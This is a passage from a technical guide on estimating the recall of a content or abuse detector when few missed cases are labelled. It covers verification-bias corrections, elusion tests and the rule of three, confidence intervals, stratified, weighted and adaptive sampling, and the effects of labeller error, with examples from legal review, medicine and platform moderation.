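| 0 | 13% | 100% |
| 1 | 27% | 89% |
| 2 | 27% | 80% |
| 3 | 18% | 73% |
| 4 | 9% | 67% |
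| 5 or more | 5% | 62% or less |

### What the correction assumes

The correction assumes that the labelled cleared items are typical of all cleared items. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) states this assumption precisely: whether somebody checks an item may depend on its recorded information, such as the test result, but not on whether it is truly a case. Statisticians call labels that meet this condition *missing at random*.

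An operator can easily break this assumption. Suppose the 9,900 labelled items include many that users had complained about, so that a missed case is five times as likely to be chosen as it would be at random. Reviewers then find about 10 missed cases instead of 2, and estimated recall falls to 44%. If reviewers instead skip encrypted files, and half of the missed cases are encrypted, they find about one, and estimated recall rises to 89%. If the operator recorded why items were chosen, it can apply the correction separately to each group, such as each file type, but this doesn't help with encrypted files if nobody labels any of them.

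Day and colleagues met an extreme version of this problem in a study of prostate cancer screening. Each man had three tests, and those with at least one positive result were advised to have a biopsy. All three tests were negative for 221 men, and only one of them had a biopsy, because separate software had spotted a possible lesion. In its basic form, the correction applies his result to the other 220, so it would estimate that they all had cancer if he did. Sensitivity barely changed after the correction, so he presumably did not have the kind of cancer the researchers were looking for. But the estimate for more than half of the participants rested on one man who was not chosen at random. Day and colleagues recommend giving the definitive test to a random share of people who test negative.

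### Labels missing for reasons tied to the label

Whether a label is available can depend on what the label would be. A bank learns about some frauds weeks before others and may never learn about the rest. Statisticians call such labels *missing not at random*.

In *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, Dervovic and Cashmore (2025) describe the most cautious response, which is to calculate recall twice, first assuming that the detector was right about every unlabelled item and then assuming that it was wrong about every one. They found the resulting bounds too far apart to be useful, even with only 10% to 30% of the labels missing. In the running example, if a team labelled every flagged item and no cleared ones, recall could be anywhere from 0.08% to 100%.

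Dervovic and Cashmore propose filling in the missing labels instead. A model estimates the chance that each unlabelled item is a case, and a computer draws a label at random with that chance. Repeating the draw many times and calculating recall each time gives a range of plausible values. They tested this on six public datasets by hiding labels they knew. When they hid 30% of the test labels at random, their estimate of recall was off by about 1.0 percentage point on average, compared with 1.5 points when they used only the remaining labels.

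Dervovic and Cashmore then chose which labels to hide so that cases made up anywhere from 10% to 90% of the hidden items. All methods did worse, and using only the remaining labels now estimated recall better than filling in the missing ones. They explain that when few of the hidden items are cases, their method adds too many cases, which lowers the recall estimate.

The way they hid the labels probably matters too. The chance of losing a label depended on whether the item was a case, but not on whether the detector had flagged it. Suppose an operator has labels for half of the flagged cases and half of the missed ones. In the running example, that is 400 flagged cases and 100 missed ones, so recall is still 80%. If people label only flagged items, recall computed from those labels is 100%. The good result for the remaining labels therefore doesn't carry over to verification bias. Filling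 in the missing labels is also risky there, because the model used to do it is trained on few or no missed cases.

An operator avoids these problems by drawing cleared items at random and labeling every item drawn. Chance alone then determines which items go unlabeled.

### Why a few missed cases matter so much

Random selection makes the correction right on average, but a single estimate can still be far off. Cronin and Vickers show this in their example of a hypothetical scan by changing only the number of cancers among the 40 patients who had a normal scan and a biopsy.

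| Missed cancers found | Corrected recall |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

One patient out of 500 can change the result by more than ten percentage points. Published results that use the correction can have the same weakness. Cronin and Vickers cite a study of a cervical cancer test with 435 participants, 122 of whom had the definitive examination. It found no missed cancers and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One missed cancer would have lowered that to 70%. A study of a heart scan, by contrast, found 32 missed cases and reported a corrected sensitivity of 65%. If it had found 25 or 40 missed cases, the estimate would have changed only to 68% or 62%.

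Cronin and Vickers also simulated test results for 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the disease, and set the area under the ROC curve to 0.75. They then revealed the true status of about 10% of the people, mostly those with high test results, and applied the correction. They did this five times on the same data, and the corrected area ranged from 0.550, barely better than guessing, to 0.852.

The corrected results averaged 0.758 over 2,000 repetitions, which was nearly right. But the middle 95% of them ranged from 0.577 to 0.860, compared with 0.728 to 0.774 when everyone's status was known. Cronin and Vickers calculate that a study of only 100 people, all of them checked, would have been about as precise.

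Checking more people helps only if some of them are likely to be missed cases. When Cronin and Vickers revealed the status of 60% of the people but almost nobody with a low test result, the middle 95% of estimates ran from 0.552 to 0.819. Revealing only 10%, spread fairly evenly over all test results, narrowed that range to 0.677–0.820. Similarly, an operator who has labelled most of the flagged items gains little from labelling the remaining flagged items.

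The usual ways of calculating a margin of error also become unreliable. The bootstrap, a popular method, draws new samples from the labelled data and measures how much the estimate varies between them. If the data contain no missed cases, the new samples contain none either, so recall is 100% every time and the calculated margin of error is zero. In the simulation with 10% of people checked, mostly those with high results, the bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. Cronin and Vickers doubt that any correction can solve the problem when the data contain no missed cases.

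### What finding nothing proves

Lawyers can check a document review with an *elusion test*, in which reviewers read a random sample of the documents the search did not retrieve. Often the sample contains no relevant documents. In one common version of the test, called "accept on zero", the review passes if the sample contains none.

Suppose an operator applies this test to the detector in the first section with a sample of 3,000 cleared items. The detector missed 200 cases among 990,000 cleared items, so the chance that the sample contains none of them is

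(1 − 200 ÷ 990,000)³⁰⁰⁰,

or 55%. The detector passes more often than not, although it misses one case in five.

An operator can still learn something from a clean sample. If a share e of the cleared items are missed cases, a random sample of n items contains none with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The largest plausible e is the one for which a clean sample would still occur 5% of the time:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05.

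Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − e) = −2.996. For small e, ln(1 − e) is almost exactly −e, so

e ≈ 3 ÷ n.

If a random sample of cleared items contains no misses, the elusion rate is at most three divided by the sample size, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

For a sample of 3,000 clean items, the limit is 0.1% of the 990,000 cleared items, or 990 missed cases. If the operator knows that the detector flagged 800 cases, recall could be as low as 800 ÷ 1,790, or 45%. The sample is compatible with 990 missed cases but doesn't show that this many are likely. The 0.1% limit also equals the overall prevalence in the traffic, so the sample alone barely shows that cases are rarer among cleared items than in unsorted traffic.

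Finding a missed case lowers the recall estimate without making it much more precise. Each missed case in the sample of 3,000 stands for 330 among all the cleared items. Estimated recall is 100% if the sample contains no missed cases, 71% if it contains one and 55% if it contains two, so a sample of this size cannot produce the true figure of 80%.

### How many labels a useful estimate takes

To estimate the elusion rate to within a relative margin d, with 95% confidence, an operator needs about

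n = 3.84 × (1 − e) ÷ (e × d²)

labels, where 3.84 is 1.96 squared. For an elusion rate of 0.0202% and a margin of 20%, this comes to about 475,000. What matters is the number of missed cases in the sample. If it contains k of them, chance variation is about √k, so a margin of 20% requires 1.96 ÷ √k to equal 0.2. That makes k about 96, and at one missed case for every 4,950 cleared items, finding 96 takes about 475,000 labels.

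That would be almost half of the cleared items, and the formula ignores the fact that the operator no longer has to guess about items with a label. The correction for a finite population is

n ÷ (1 + n ÷ N),

where N is the number of cleared items. It lowers the requirement to about 321,000. At one minute per label, this would take one person roughly three years of full-time work.

| Margin on the elusion rate | Labels needed | After the finite-population correction | Resulting range for recall |
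|---|---|---|---|
| ±50% | 76,000 | 71,000 | 73% to 89% |
| ±20% | 475,000 | 321,000 | 77% to 83% |
| ±10% | 1,900,000 | 651,000 | 78% to 82% |

The correction applies only if the operator wants to know how many cases the detector missed in this batch of 990,000. An operator who wants to estimate the detector's elusion rate on all similar traffic still needs 475,000 labels for a 20% margin, because the whole batch is then only a sample of that traffic.

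These numbers are high because missed cases are rare. The same 20% margin would require about 4,700 labels at an elusion rate of 2%, and about 270 at 26%, the highest rate in the study of remote jobs.

### Confidence intervals for recall

An operator who can review only a small sample should report a range instead of a single figure. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) compares nine ways to calculate such a range, mainly for legal document review.

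Point estimates of recall from small samples tend to be too high. In Webber's example, a search retrieves 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 among the 100,000 documents it does not retrieve, so recall is 25%. A random sample of 100 unretrieved documents contains three relevant ones on average. If it happens to contain five, estimated recall is about 17%, 8 points too low. If it contains only one, estimated recall is about 50%, 25 points too high. Because these errors do not cancel out, the average estimate is 31% with samples of 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents. For the detector in the first section, samples of 3,000 cleared items give an average estimate of 84% when true recall is 80%.

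The standard confidence interval for recall extends equally far on either side of the estimate. When the sample of cleared items contains no missed cases, it adds nothing to the margin of error. If the number of flagged cases is also known, the interval runs from 100% to 100%. In Webber's simulations resembling large legal reviews, standard 95% intervals contained true recall only 86% of the time on average.

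Webber recommends a method that works by simulation:

1. Start from a mathematical description of which numbers of cases are plausible in each pile before anyone has looked. Webber uses a distribution called the beta-binomial, with settings that have little influence on the result.
2. Update it with the sample, so that numbers that fit the sample become more plausible.
3. Draw a plausible number of cases for the flagged pile and another for the cleared pile, and calculate recall from them.
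4. Repeat this 40,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If the sample of cleared items contained no missed case, set the upper limit to 100%.

In the same simulations, these intervals contained true recall 95% of the time on average. They are also asymmetric where they should be. Webber recalculated results from TREC, a series of public evaluations of search systems. For one team with an estimated recall of 87%, the standard interval ran from 83% to 90%, and Webber's from 62% to 88%. For another team, the standard interval reached 107%, although recall can't exceed 100%.

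If the 800 flagged cases are known exactly, Webber's method gives roughly these intervals for the detector in the first section:

| Sample of cleared items | Missed cases found | Estimated recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 100% | 49% to 100% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 71% | 34% to 96% |
| 30,000 | 6 | 80% | 66% to 90% |

The lower limit for a clean sample is 49% here and 45% under the rule of three, because the two methods define and calculate the limit differently. In practice, the operator also has to estimate the flagged cases from a sample, which widens the intervals. Webber found that using about 80% of the labels on unretrieved items gave close to the narrowest interval for recall in most situations, though the estimate of precision is then worse.

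### The incentive to draw small samples

Webber points out that people who evaluate their own search have an incentive to keep the sample small if they report only the single estimate. A smaller sample is less likely to contain a missed case, and if it contains none, estimated recall is 100%. Reporting the lower limit instead reverses the incentive, as the running example shows.

| Cleared items labelled | Chance of finding none of the 200 missed cases | Lowest plausible recall if none turns up |
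|---|---|---|
| 500 | 90% | 12% |
| 3,000 | 55% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 13% | 73% |
| 30,000 | 0.2% | 89% |

An operator who wants to report 100% recall has reason to label only 500 cleared items, because a sample that small will contain no misses nine times in ten. Showing that recall is at least 70% takes about 9,000 cleared items with no misses among them, and this detector would probably fail that test even though its recall is 80%. A client or regulator who sets the target as a lower limit on recall therefore also has to allow samples large enough for a good detector to pass.

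### Sampling until the result looks good

A team that fails an elusion test can improve its search and test again. In *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) describe this as common practice in legal reviews that use software to rank documents. Reviewers read the highest-ranked documents until few relevant ones turn up, then sample what is left. If the sample contains a relevant document, they add the sample to the training data, continue the review and later draw a new sample. They stop when a sample passes.

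The review is most likely to stop when a sample happens to make the detector look better than it is. Suppose the operator of the detector in the first section retrains it after every failed test, and the retraining achieves nothing. Each sample of 3,000 has a 55% chance of containing no missed cases, so the detector passes within three attempts 91% of the time. A detector that had missed 990 cases would pass a single test only 5% of the time, which is what the 95% confidence of the rule of three means. With ten attempts, it would pass at least once 40% of the time, so the operator could not honestly claim 95% confidence after the tenth.

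Lewis and colleagues show that the problem also arises when a team draws only one sample but checks it repeatedly. Suppose every document in a large collection is relevant and the team wants to find half of them. It sets aside a random sample of ten to measure its progress and stops as soon as the review has reached five of the ten. Average recall at that point is about 45%, not 50%, because the team stops the first time the sample meets the target.

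Their remedy is to aim higher by an amount fixed in advance. For 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%, the review must continue until it has found the following numbers:

| Relevant documents in the sample | Number the review has to find | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

The first row is easy to check. If a review has found less than 80% of all relevant documents, the chance that it has found all 14 in the sample is below 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. A small sample takes little work to draw but can add work later, because the team has to continue until it has found every document in the sample, even the most obscure. For one topic, Lewis and colleagues found that the longest of 100 simulated reviews took 14 times as much work with 14 sample documents as with 30.

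An operator can use the same numbers to set a detector's threshold. They label a random sample of all traffic until they find 50 cases, which takes about 50,000 labels at a prevalence of 0.1%, and then lower the threshold until the detector flags 45 of the 50. Choosing a threshold on test cases usually inflates the recall measured on them, but here the higher target compensates for that, provided the sample did not influence the detector's scores.

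Someone who expects to retrain and retest can instead set a maximum number of tests beforehand and make each one stricter. With five tests at 99% confidence each, the chance that a bad detector passes any of them is at most 5%. Each test then needs a fresh random sample of about 4,600 items, all clean, instead of 3,000, to show that the elusion rate is at most 0.1%.

### Checking the reviewed items too

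Sampling only the cleared items leaves the decisions on the other items unchecked. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from an association of specialists in legal document review, argues that elusion samples alone can greatly overstate recall. In the kind of review it discusses, people read the documents that the software ranks highest and mark each one relevant or not relevant. An elusion sample covers only the documents that nobody read, and the usual calculation of recall assumes that the reviewers marked all the others correctly.

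The article illustrates this with a collection of 5,000,000 documents:

| | Marked relevant | Marked not relevant | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant documents in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

With only the sample of unread documents, estimated recall is 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. With all three samples, it is 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%. Almost all of the drop comes from relevant documents that reviewers had rejected. Removing the 25,000 documents they wrongly accepted would by itself lower recall only to 74%.

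The numbers are invented, and reviewers would be doing a very poor job if 40% of the documents they marked as not relevant were in fact relevant. If 5% were, recall would be 66%. But ACEDS cites large gaps in real reviews. In a 2024 comparison by Maura Grossman and four colleagues, the elusion method put recall at 94% where the fuller method put it at 65%, and at 91% where the fuller method put it at 55%. These are among five gaps that the article picks out, so they may not be typical. In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave reported a review in which an elusion sample put recall at 100%. An expert put it at 64% after reading a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how the review had treated each document.

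The proposed remedy is to draw separate random samples from the documents marked relevant, those marked not relevant and those that nobody read. A US federal court ordered this in 2018 in a case about chicken price-fixing. According to an ACEDS article, courts have since required it in lawsuits against Uber and over insulin prices, after defendants proposed to sample only the unread documents. The article's author works for a document review company and advised the plaintiffs' lawyers in both cases. The judge in the insulin case stressed that the decision rested on a limited record.

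Redgrave notes that its two figures do not contradict each other. The 100% describes what the software left unread, and the 64% describes the software and the reviewers together. The same distinction applies to any detector whose alarms go to a person. If reviewers of the detector in the first section wrongly dismiss 100 of the 800 flagged cases, the detector's recall is still 80%, but the whole system catches only 700 of 1,000 cases, or 70%. An operator who counts the 700 confirmed cases and estimates the missed ones from cleared items alone gets 700 ÷ 900, or 78%, which matches neither the detector's recall nor the whole system's. About one in 93 of the 9,300 dismissed alarms is a wrongly dismissed case, so random sampling finds these cases much more easily than those among the cleared items.

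Items can also drop out before they reach the detector. Lawyers often narrow a collection with search terms before the software ranks what remains. In an example from ACEDS, the search terms retrieve 50% of the relevant documents and the review finds 70% of those, so the whole process finds only 35%. An elusion sample from the ranked documents would miss everything the search terms excluded. Similarly, if a chatbot monitor uses a fast classifier to decide what a slower model examines, the operator should sample from everything that got through, including exchanges that were never passed to the slower model.

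## Score-guided samples and labelling errors

Simple random samples of cleared items are inefficient because nearly every label goes to a benign item. An operator can often use labels better by choosing which cleared items people check based on an *auxiliary score*, a risk score from a second model. The score never counts as a label. It might come from a slower model than the detector or from a classifier trained for the purpose.

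Checking mostly suspicious items doesn't bias the estimate if the operator knows how likely each item was to be drawn and weights each result by the inverse of that probability.

### Stratified sampling

The simplest method divides the cleared items into groups, called strata, by auxiliary score. The operator labels a random sample from each stratum, scales up each result separately, as in the Begg and Greenes correction, and adds the results.

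The detector in the first section missed 200 cases among 990,000 cleared items. Suppose an auxiliary score places all 200 among the 90,000 highest-scoring items. The operator labels 9,000 of these and 500 of the other 900,000. On average, the sample contains 20 missed cases, each representing ten, and the 95% interval for recall runs from about 74% to 87%. A simple random sample would need 99,000 labels, a tenth of all cleared items, to match the precision of these 9,500.

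A poor score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) simulated 20,000 items, 20% of which were cases. They sampled up to 200 items from each of ten score bands and used the labels to estimate how likely an item was to be a case at each score. The estimated share of cases was 20.4% with a strong classifier (95% interval 19.9% to 20.9%) and 19.7% with a weak one, whose interval was almost three times as wide. Adding up the raw scores as if they were probabilities gave 40% and 35%, so a score that is good enough for choosing items can still be useless as a label.

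Reusing old labels on new traffic is riskier. When Wu and Resnick raised the share of cases to 60% and applied what they had learned from the weak classifier's old scores, one standard method estimated 24%. Another method estimated this share correctly, but in a different simulation it estimated 98% when the true share was 33%. Each method works if a particular property of the data has stayed the same since the old labels were made. An operator may not know what has changed, and labelling a fresh sample avoids that problem.

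The detector's own verdict also divides items into two strata, flagged and cleared. *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data* derives how to split labels between them to get the narrowest interval for recall. With random sampling inside each stratum, the best ratio of flagged to cleared labels is

√[(e ÷ (1 − e)) ÷ (p ÷ (1 − p))],

where e is the elusion rate and p is precision. For the detector in the first section, this is about 0.048, or one flagged item for every 21 cleared ones.

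### How to choose strata

Wei and colleagues recommend stratified sampling for reports under the Digital Services Act. They argue that the cost of labels matters legally as well as practically. EU law protects the freedom to conduct a business, so a duty to report recall must not burden platforms out of proportion to its purpose.

They tested the method on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of which human raters had judged toxic. A simple filter removed the 57,000 comments that contained any of ten keywords. Of those, 58% were toxic, so the filter's recall was only 33%. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, but a filter that removed nothing would have scored 94%.

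Wei and colleagues then hid the labels and tried to estimate the share of toxic comments among those the filter had let through. The true share was 4.1%, and they wanted an estimate within a fifth of that, which would place recall between 28.9% and 37.9%. A simple random sample needs about 2,200 labels for this. To reduce the number of labels, they trained a language model to score comments for toxicity and compared several ways of using the scores.

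They first had to decide where to divide the scores. Bins with equal numbers of comments worked better than bins that each covered an equal range of scores. They also had to divide the labels among the bins. The best number of labels for a bin is proportional to

N × √(q × (1 − q)),

where N is the number of comments in the bin and q is the share of them that are toxic. Nobody knows q beforehand, so Wei and colleagues used *pilot allocation*. They labelled a fixed number of comments in every bin, estimated q from these and distributed the remaining labels accordingly. They also added one imaginary toxic comment and one imaginary harmless one to each bin's pilot, so that a bin with no toxic comments in its pilot would still get more labels.

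The best combination saved up to half the labels, while the worst did no better than simple random sampling. Using too many bins wasted labels on pilots.

Pilot allocation is much less useful when missed cases are very rare. Suppose the operator of the detector in the first section makes ten equal bins and the top one contains all 200 missed cases. Nine times in ten, a pilot of 50 labels per bin would find none of them. The imaginary items would then make all the bins look alike, and the operator would spread the remaining labels evenly, as in a simple random sample. Wei and colleagues also found that the pilot needs to be larger when a smaller share of comments is toxic.

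Wei and colleagues also estimated what share of personal attacks moderators had removed from six Reddit communities. They labelled 400 visible comments in each, and calculated that stratified sampling needed 15% to 42% fewer labels than simple random sampling for an equally precise estimate. Estimated recall was 9.9% in r/politics and 83.6% in r/legaladvice. These are upper limits, because they had to count every removed comment as a personal attack. Moderators of r/legaladvice also remove many comments for being off topic, so its true recall could be much lower.

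The published intervals also seem too narrow. For r/legaladvice, the interval for recall is 81% to 86%, based on six attacks among 400 comments. In a simple random sample, six in 400 would give an interval of 70% to 92%, even if every removed comment was an attack. Stratified sampling needed only a third fewer labels than simple random sampling for that subreddit, which is not nearly enough to explain the difference.

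### Weighted sampling at Pinterest

Strata treat all items in the same bin alike. Dobi and colleagues instead give every item on Pinterest its own chance of selection. An item's weight is

Cᵛ × (sᵍ + ε),

where C is the number of views and s is the auxiliary score, taken from Pinterest's safety models. The exponents v and g determine how strongly views and scores affect selection, and Pinterest sets both to 1. The system draws items with probabilities proportional to their weights, a language model labels them, and the estimated share of views that went to rule-breaking content is

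Σ(C × Y ÷ p) ÷ Σ(C ÷ p),

where Y is 1 for an item that breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, and p is the item's draw probability. Both sums run over the sampled items. Dividing by p cancels the effect of the weights, because an item that was ten times as likely to be drawn counts a tenth as much. To count missed cases instead of views, an operator can draw only from cleared items, set v to zero and replace C with 1 in the estimate.

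The small constant ε keeps every item eligible, even one with a score of zero. If some items had no chance of selection, weighting the others could not make up for their absence. New posts and other items without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median score. But eligible items can still be very unlikely to be drawn. In one of the team's simulations, ε is a millionth, which would make an item with a score of zero about 200,000 times less likely to be drawn than an item with the same number of views and a score of 0.2.

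Pinterest has run the system every day for more than a year. In three policy areas, the share of rule-breaking items in the sample was 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as high as in a sample weighted by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the company can typically detect relative changes of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. This gain in efficiency does not show that the estimates are accurate.

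Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation where 0.5% of items broke the rule, raising the exponent g from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%, but at 4 the interval was almost three times as wide as at 1, because a few unlikely draws with very large weights dominate the result.

Dobi and colleagues also simulated a score that became worse at separating rule-breaking items from others. The estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average, but the interval widened by up to 63%. This is reassuring about a score that deteriorates for all items, but less so about an evasion technique that gives one group of cases scores close to zero.

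### Adaptive sampling

A sampling plan can also change as labels come in. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, propose a method that works in stages:

1. Use existing scores to estimate each item's chance of being a case.
2. Calculate which items would do most to make the estimate more precise, and draw a small batch with probabilities that favour them.
3. Have people label the batch, and record how likely each item was to be drawn.
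4. Update the estimated chances and draw the next batch.

When each item has one definite label, their formula for the best probabilities for estimating recall is simple. A cleared item's probability of being sampled should be proportional to its estimated chance of being a case times R, the recall estimated so far. For a flagged item, R is replaced by 1 − R. If recall is about 80%, a cleared item is therefore four times as likely to be sampled as a flagged one with the same estimated chance of being a case, because finding another missed case would move the estimate four times as far as finding another caught one.

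The method gives the right answer in the long run only if every case can still be drawn at every stage. Marchant and Rubinstein ensure this by never letting an item's estimated chance of being a case reach zero and by setting a minimum on how much a possible case counts. An operator can also draw a fixed share of labels from the whole pool regardless of score, which Marchant and Rubinstein suggest for people who want to reuse the labels to estimate other measures. If the share is 10%, no item can count more than ten times as much as it would in a simple random sample.

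They used the method to estimate the F1 score on seven datasets, five of which had between 580 and 3,381 benign items per case. After 2,000 labels, their method had the lowest average squared error, or tied for the lowest, on six of the seven. On a dataset of product listings, simple random sampling and stratified sampling both had at least ten times the error of the methods that favoured likely cases. However, the stratified version allocated labels in proportion to stratum size, so the comparison is weak evidence about the pilot allocation that Wei and colleagues recommend. When the original scores were accurate, adapting the plan made little difference.

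### Cases that fool both models

People who evade a detector usually try to make their cases look benign, so the auxiliary model may also give those cases low scores. Suppose that only 100 of the 200 missed cases are among the 90,000 high-score items, and the other 100 are among the 900,000 low-score items. The operator again labels 9,000 high-score items and 500 low-score ones.

The chance that the 500 low-score labels include none of the 100 hidden cases is

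(1 − 100 ÷ 900,000)⁵⁰⁰,

or 95%. Any that do turn up stand for 1,800 each. If the estimate for the high-score items is exactly right, the possible results are as follows.

| Hidden cases among the 500 labels | Chance | Estimated missed cases | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.6% | 100 | 89% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 1,900 | 30% |
| 2 or more | 0.1% | 3,700 or more | 18% or less |

Over many samples, the estimated number of missed cases averages 200, so the estimator is unbiased. But an operator who draws one sample will nearly always conclude that recall is about 89%, when it is 80%.

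The low-score sample contained no missed cases, so it adds nothing to the width of the usual confidence interval for recall. That interval runs from about 83% to 95% and excludes the true value. Labelling half of the high-score items would narrow it to between 87% and 91%, still around the wrong figure. The rule of three better reflects the uncertainty. If 500 labelled low-score items include no missed cases, there could still be up to 5,400 among all the low-score items, and recall could be as low as 13%.

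If the operator knew where the hidden cases were, the formula for dividing labels would assign about three quarters of the labels to low-score items, instead of 5%. Adaptive sampling can make the problem worse, because each clean batch from the low-score items lowers their estimated risk, and the method then checks fewer of them.

### What it takes to find the hidden cases

The most dependable remedy is to reserve some labels for items drawn at random regardless of score. However, the operator would need to label about 27,000 low-score items for a 95% chance of finding even one of the hidden cases, and about 120,000 to estimate their number to within 50%. Spreading the work out makes it manageable, though the first hidden case may take months to appear. At 500 low-score items a week, the operator will have 26,000 labels after a year, which is nearly enough for the 95% chance if hidden cases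 remain equally common.

Auxiliary scores based on unrelated signals can help find some hidden cases sooner. For example, a request may look innocent but come from an account that has sent 50 variations of it. If a score based on account behaviour moved half of the hidden cases into the high-score stratum, the typical estimate of recall would fall from 89% to 84%. The operator would have to compute this score for every cleared item, which might reduce users' privacy, and attackers could learn to evade it too.

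A second language model that reads the same text may not provide an independent signal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes. Errors were substantially more correlated between accurate models and between models that shared a developer or a base architecture. The study didn't test attempts to evade a detector, but it gives little reason to expect that a better model from the same company would catch what the first one missed.

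Using attack families from the test corpus to guide the search takes less labelling. The operator runs the corpus through both models, looks for families that both miss, and makes a separate stratum of cleared items with similar features. Suppose the 100 hidden cases are all written in a cipher, and a simple rule selects the 20,000 low-score items with unusual patterns of letters. Labelling 2,000 of these would find about ten hidden cases, each representing ten, and bring the estimate back to about 80%. This works only for known families, so it can't replace the random share.

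### When labels are wrong

All these calculations assume that the labels are correct. When missed cases are rare, even a labeller who is right more than 99% of the time can make the estimate badly wrong.

Suppose a labeller recognises 90% of cases and wrongly marks 0.5% of benign items as cases. A simple random sample of 30,000 cleared items contains about six missed cases. The labeller recognises five or six of them but also marks about 150 benign items as cases. About 96% of the apparent misses are therefore errors, and recall calculated from them would be about 13% instead of 80%.

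Cases the labeller misses distort the recall estimate much less than false positives do. If the labeller still overlooked 10% of cases but never marked a benign item, estimated recall would be about 82%. Pinterest therefore designs the instructions for its language-model labeller to minimise false positives while keeping recall acceptable.

Score-guided sampling can magnify such errors. Among the 500 low-score items in the earlier example, this labeller would wrongly mark two or three. Each would stand for 1,800 items, so they would add about 4,500 missed cases that don't exist to the estimate. To limit this, Dobi and colleagues find the marked items that most affect an estimate and send them to experts before accepting a sudden change.

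### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the operator knows how often the labeller makes each kind of error, there is a standard correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. The share of items that the labeller marks, a, is made up of real cases recognised and benign items wrongly marked:

a = r × e + f × (1 − e),

where e is the true elusion rate, r is the share of cases that the labeller recognises and f is the share of benign items wrongly marked. Solving for e gives

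e = (a − f) ÷ (r − f).

In the example, a is 0.518%, r is 90% and f is 0.5%. The corrected elusion rate is 0.018% ÷ 89.5%, or about 0.02%, which matches the true rate.

The operator has to estimate f, and a tiny error in the estimate changes the result completely. This table keeps a and r at their true values and varies only the estimate.

| Assumed share of benign items wrongly marked | Corrected number of missed cases | Estimated recall |
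|---|---|---|
| 0.45% | 753 | 52% |
| 0.49% | 311 | 72% |
| 0.50% | 200 | 80% |
| 0.51% | 89 | 90% |
| 0.52% | −21 | impossible |

To measure f to within 0.01 percentage points, the operator would need about 1.9 million items known to be benign, almost twice the detector's entire traffic. Even if the operator knew f exactly, chance variation would make the corrected rate zero or negative in about a third of samples of 30,000 items.

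The correction fails here because missed cases are so rare that a and f are almost equal, and the operator needs the small difference between them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction is also unstable when r − f is small, meaning the labeller can barely tell cases from benign items, but here r − f is 89.5%.

Impossible results do occur in published work. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrects estimates of how often language models recommend products that aren't in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the relevant error rate was based on only three labels, and three of the four corrected estimates were below zero.

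*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets a corrected rate to zero whenever the apparent rate is below the labeller's false-positive rate, estimated at 3.2%. That estimate came from three errors in 94 items, so the true false-positive rate could plausibly be between 1.1% and 9.0%. Setting negative corrected rates to zero is common, but an operator who did this for an elusion rate would report 100% recall.

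The correction also can't help if the labeller marks nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model that checked a company's customer-service agents and recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault. On one set of conversations the model reported no faults, so reweighting its reports could not show how many faults there were.

A confidence interval for the corrected rate should include the uncertainty in r and f. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives such an interval and a method for dividing labels between measuring r and measuring f. In the example, nearly all of those labels should go to benign items, because an error in f changes the result almost 5,000 times as much as an equal error in r.

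The operator could instead have reliable people label a random sample, and use machine labels on the remaining items only to make the estimate from that sample more precise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* considers one such estimator, PPI++, which does not depend on a separate estimate of f. With the labeller in the example, however, even unlimited machine labels would reduce the variance by only about 3%. The operator would still need almost as many human labels as without them.

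### Second review and human error

Having a second person review every item that the first labeller marked is much more efficient. In the sample of 30,000, that is about 155 items. If the second reviewer were always right, the review would remove every false mark, and the operator could divide the remaining count by 90% to allow for the cases that the first labeller missed.

Second reviewers also make mistakes, often on the same items. The 150 benign items marked by mistake have already misled one person, and many are probably borderline. Dobi and colleagues find that their labeller's false positives are rarely plainly harmless. If the second reviewer independently marked 0.5% of benign items, fewer than one of the 150 false marks would be confirmed. If the reviewer instead confirmed a tenth of them and 90% of the real cases, 15 errors would remain alongside about five missed cases. A clearer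 definition of a case may then help the operator more than a third reviewer would.

Reviewers should not see earlier verdicts. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the form for human labellers showed the automated verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls people towards agreeing with it. Reviewing only disputed labels misses errors that both sides overlooked. An expert can find some of these by checking a random sample of labels.

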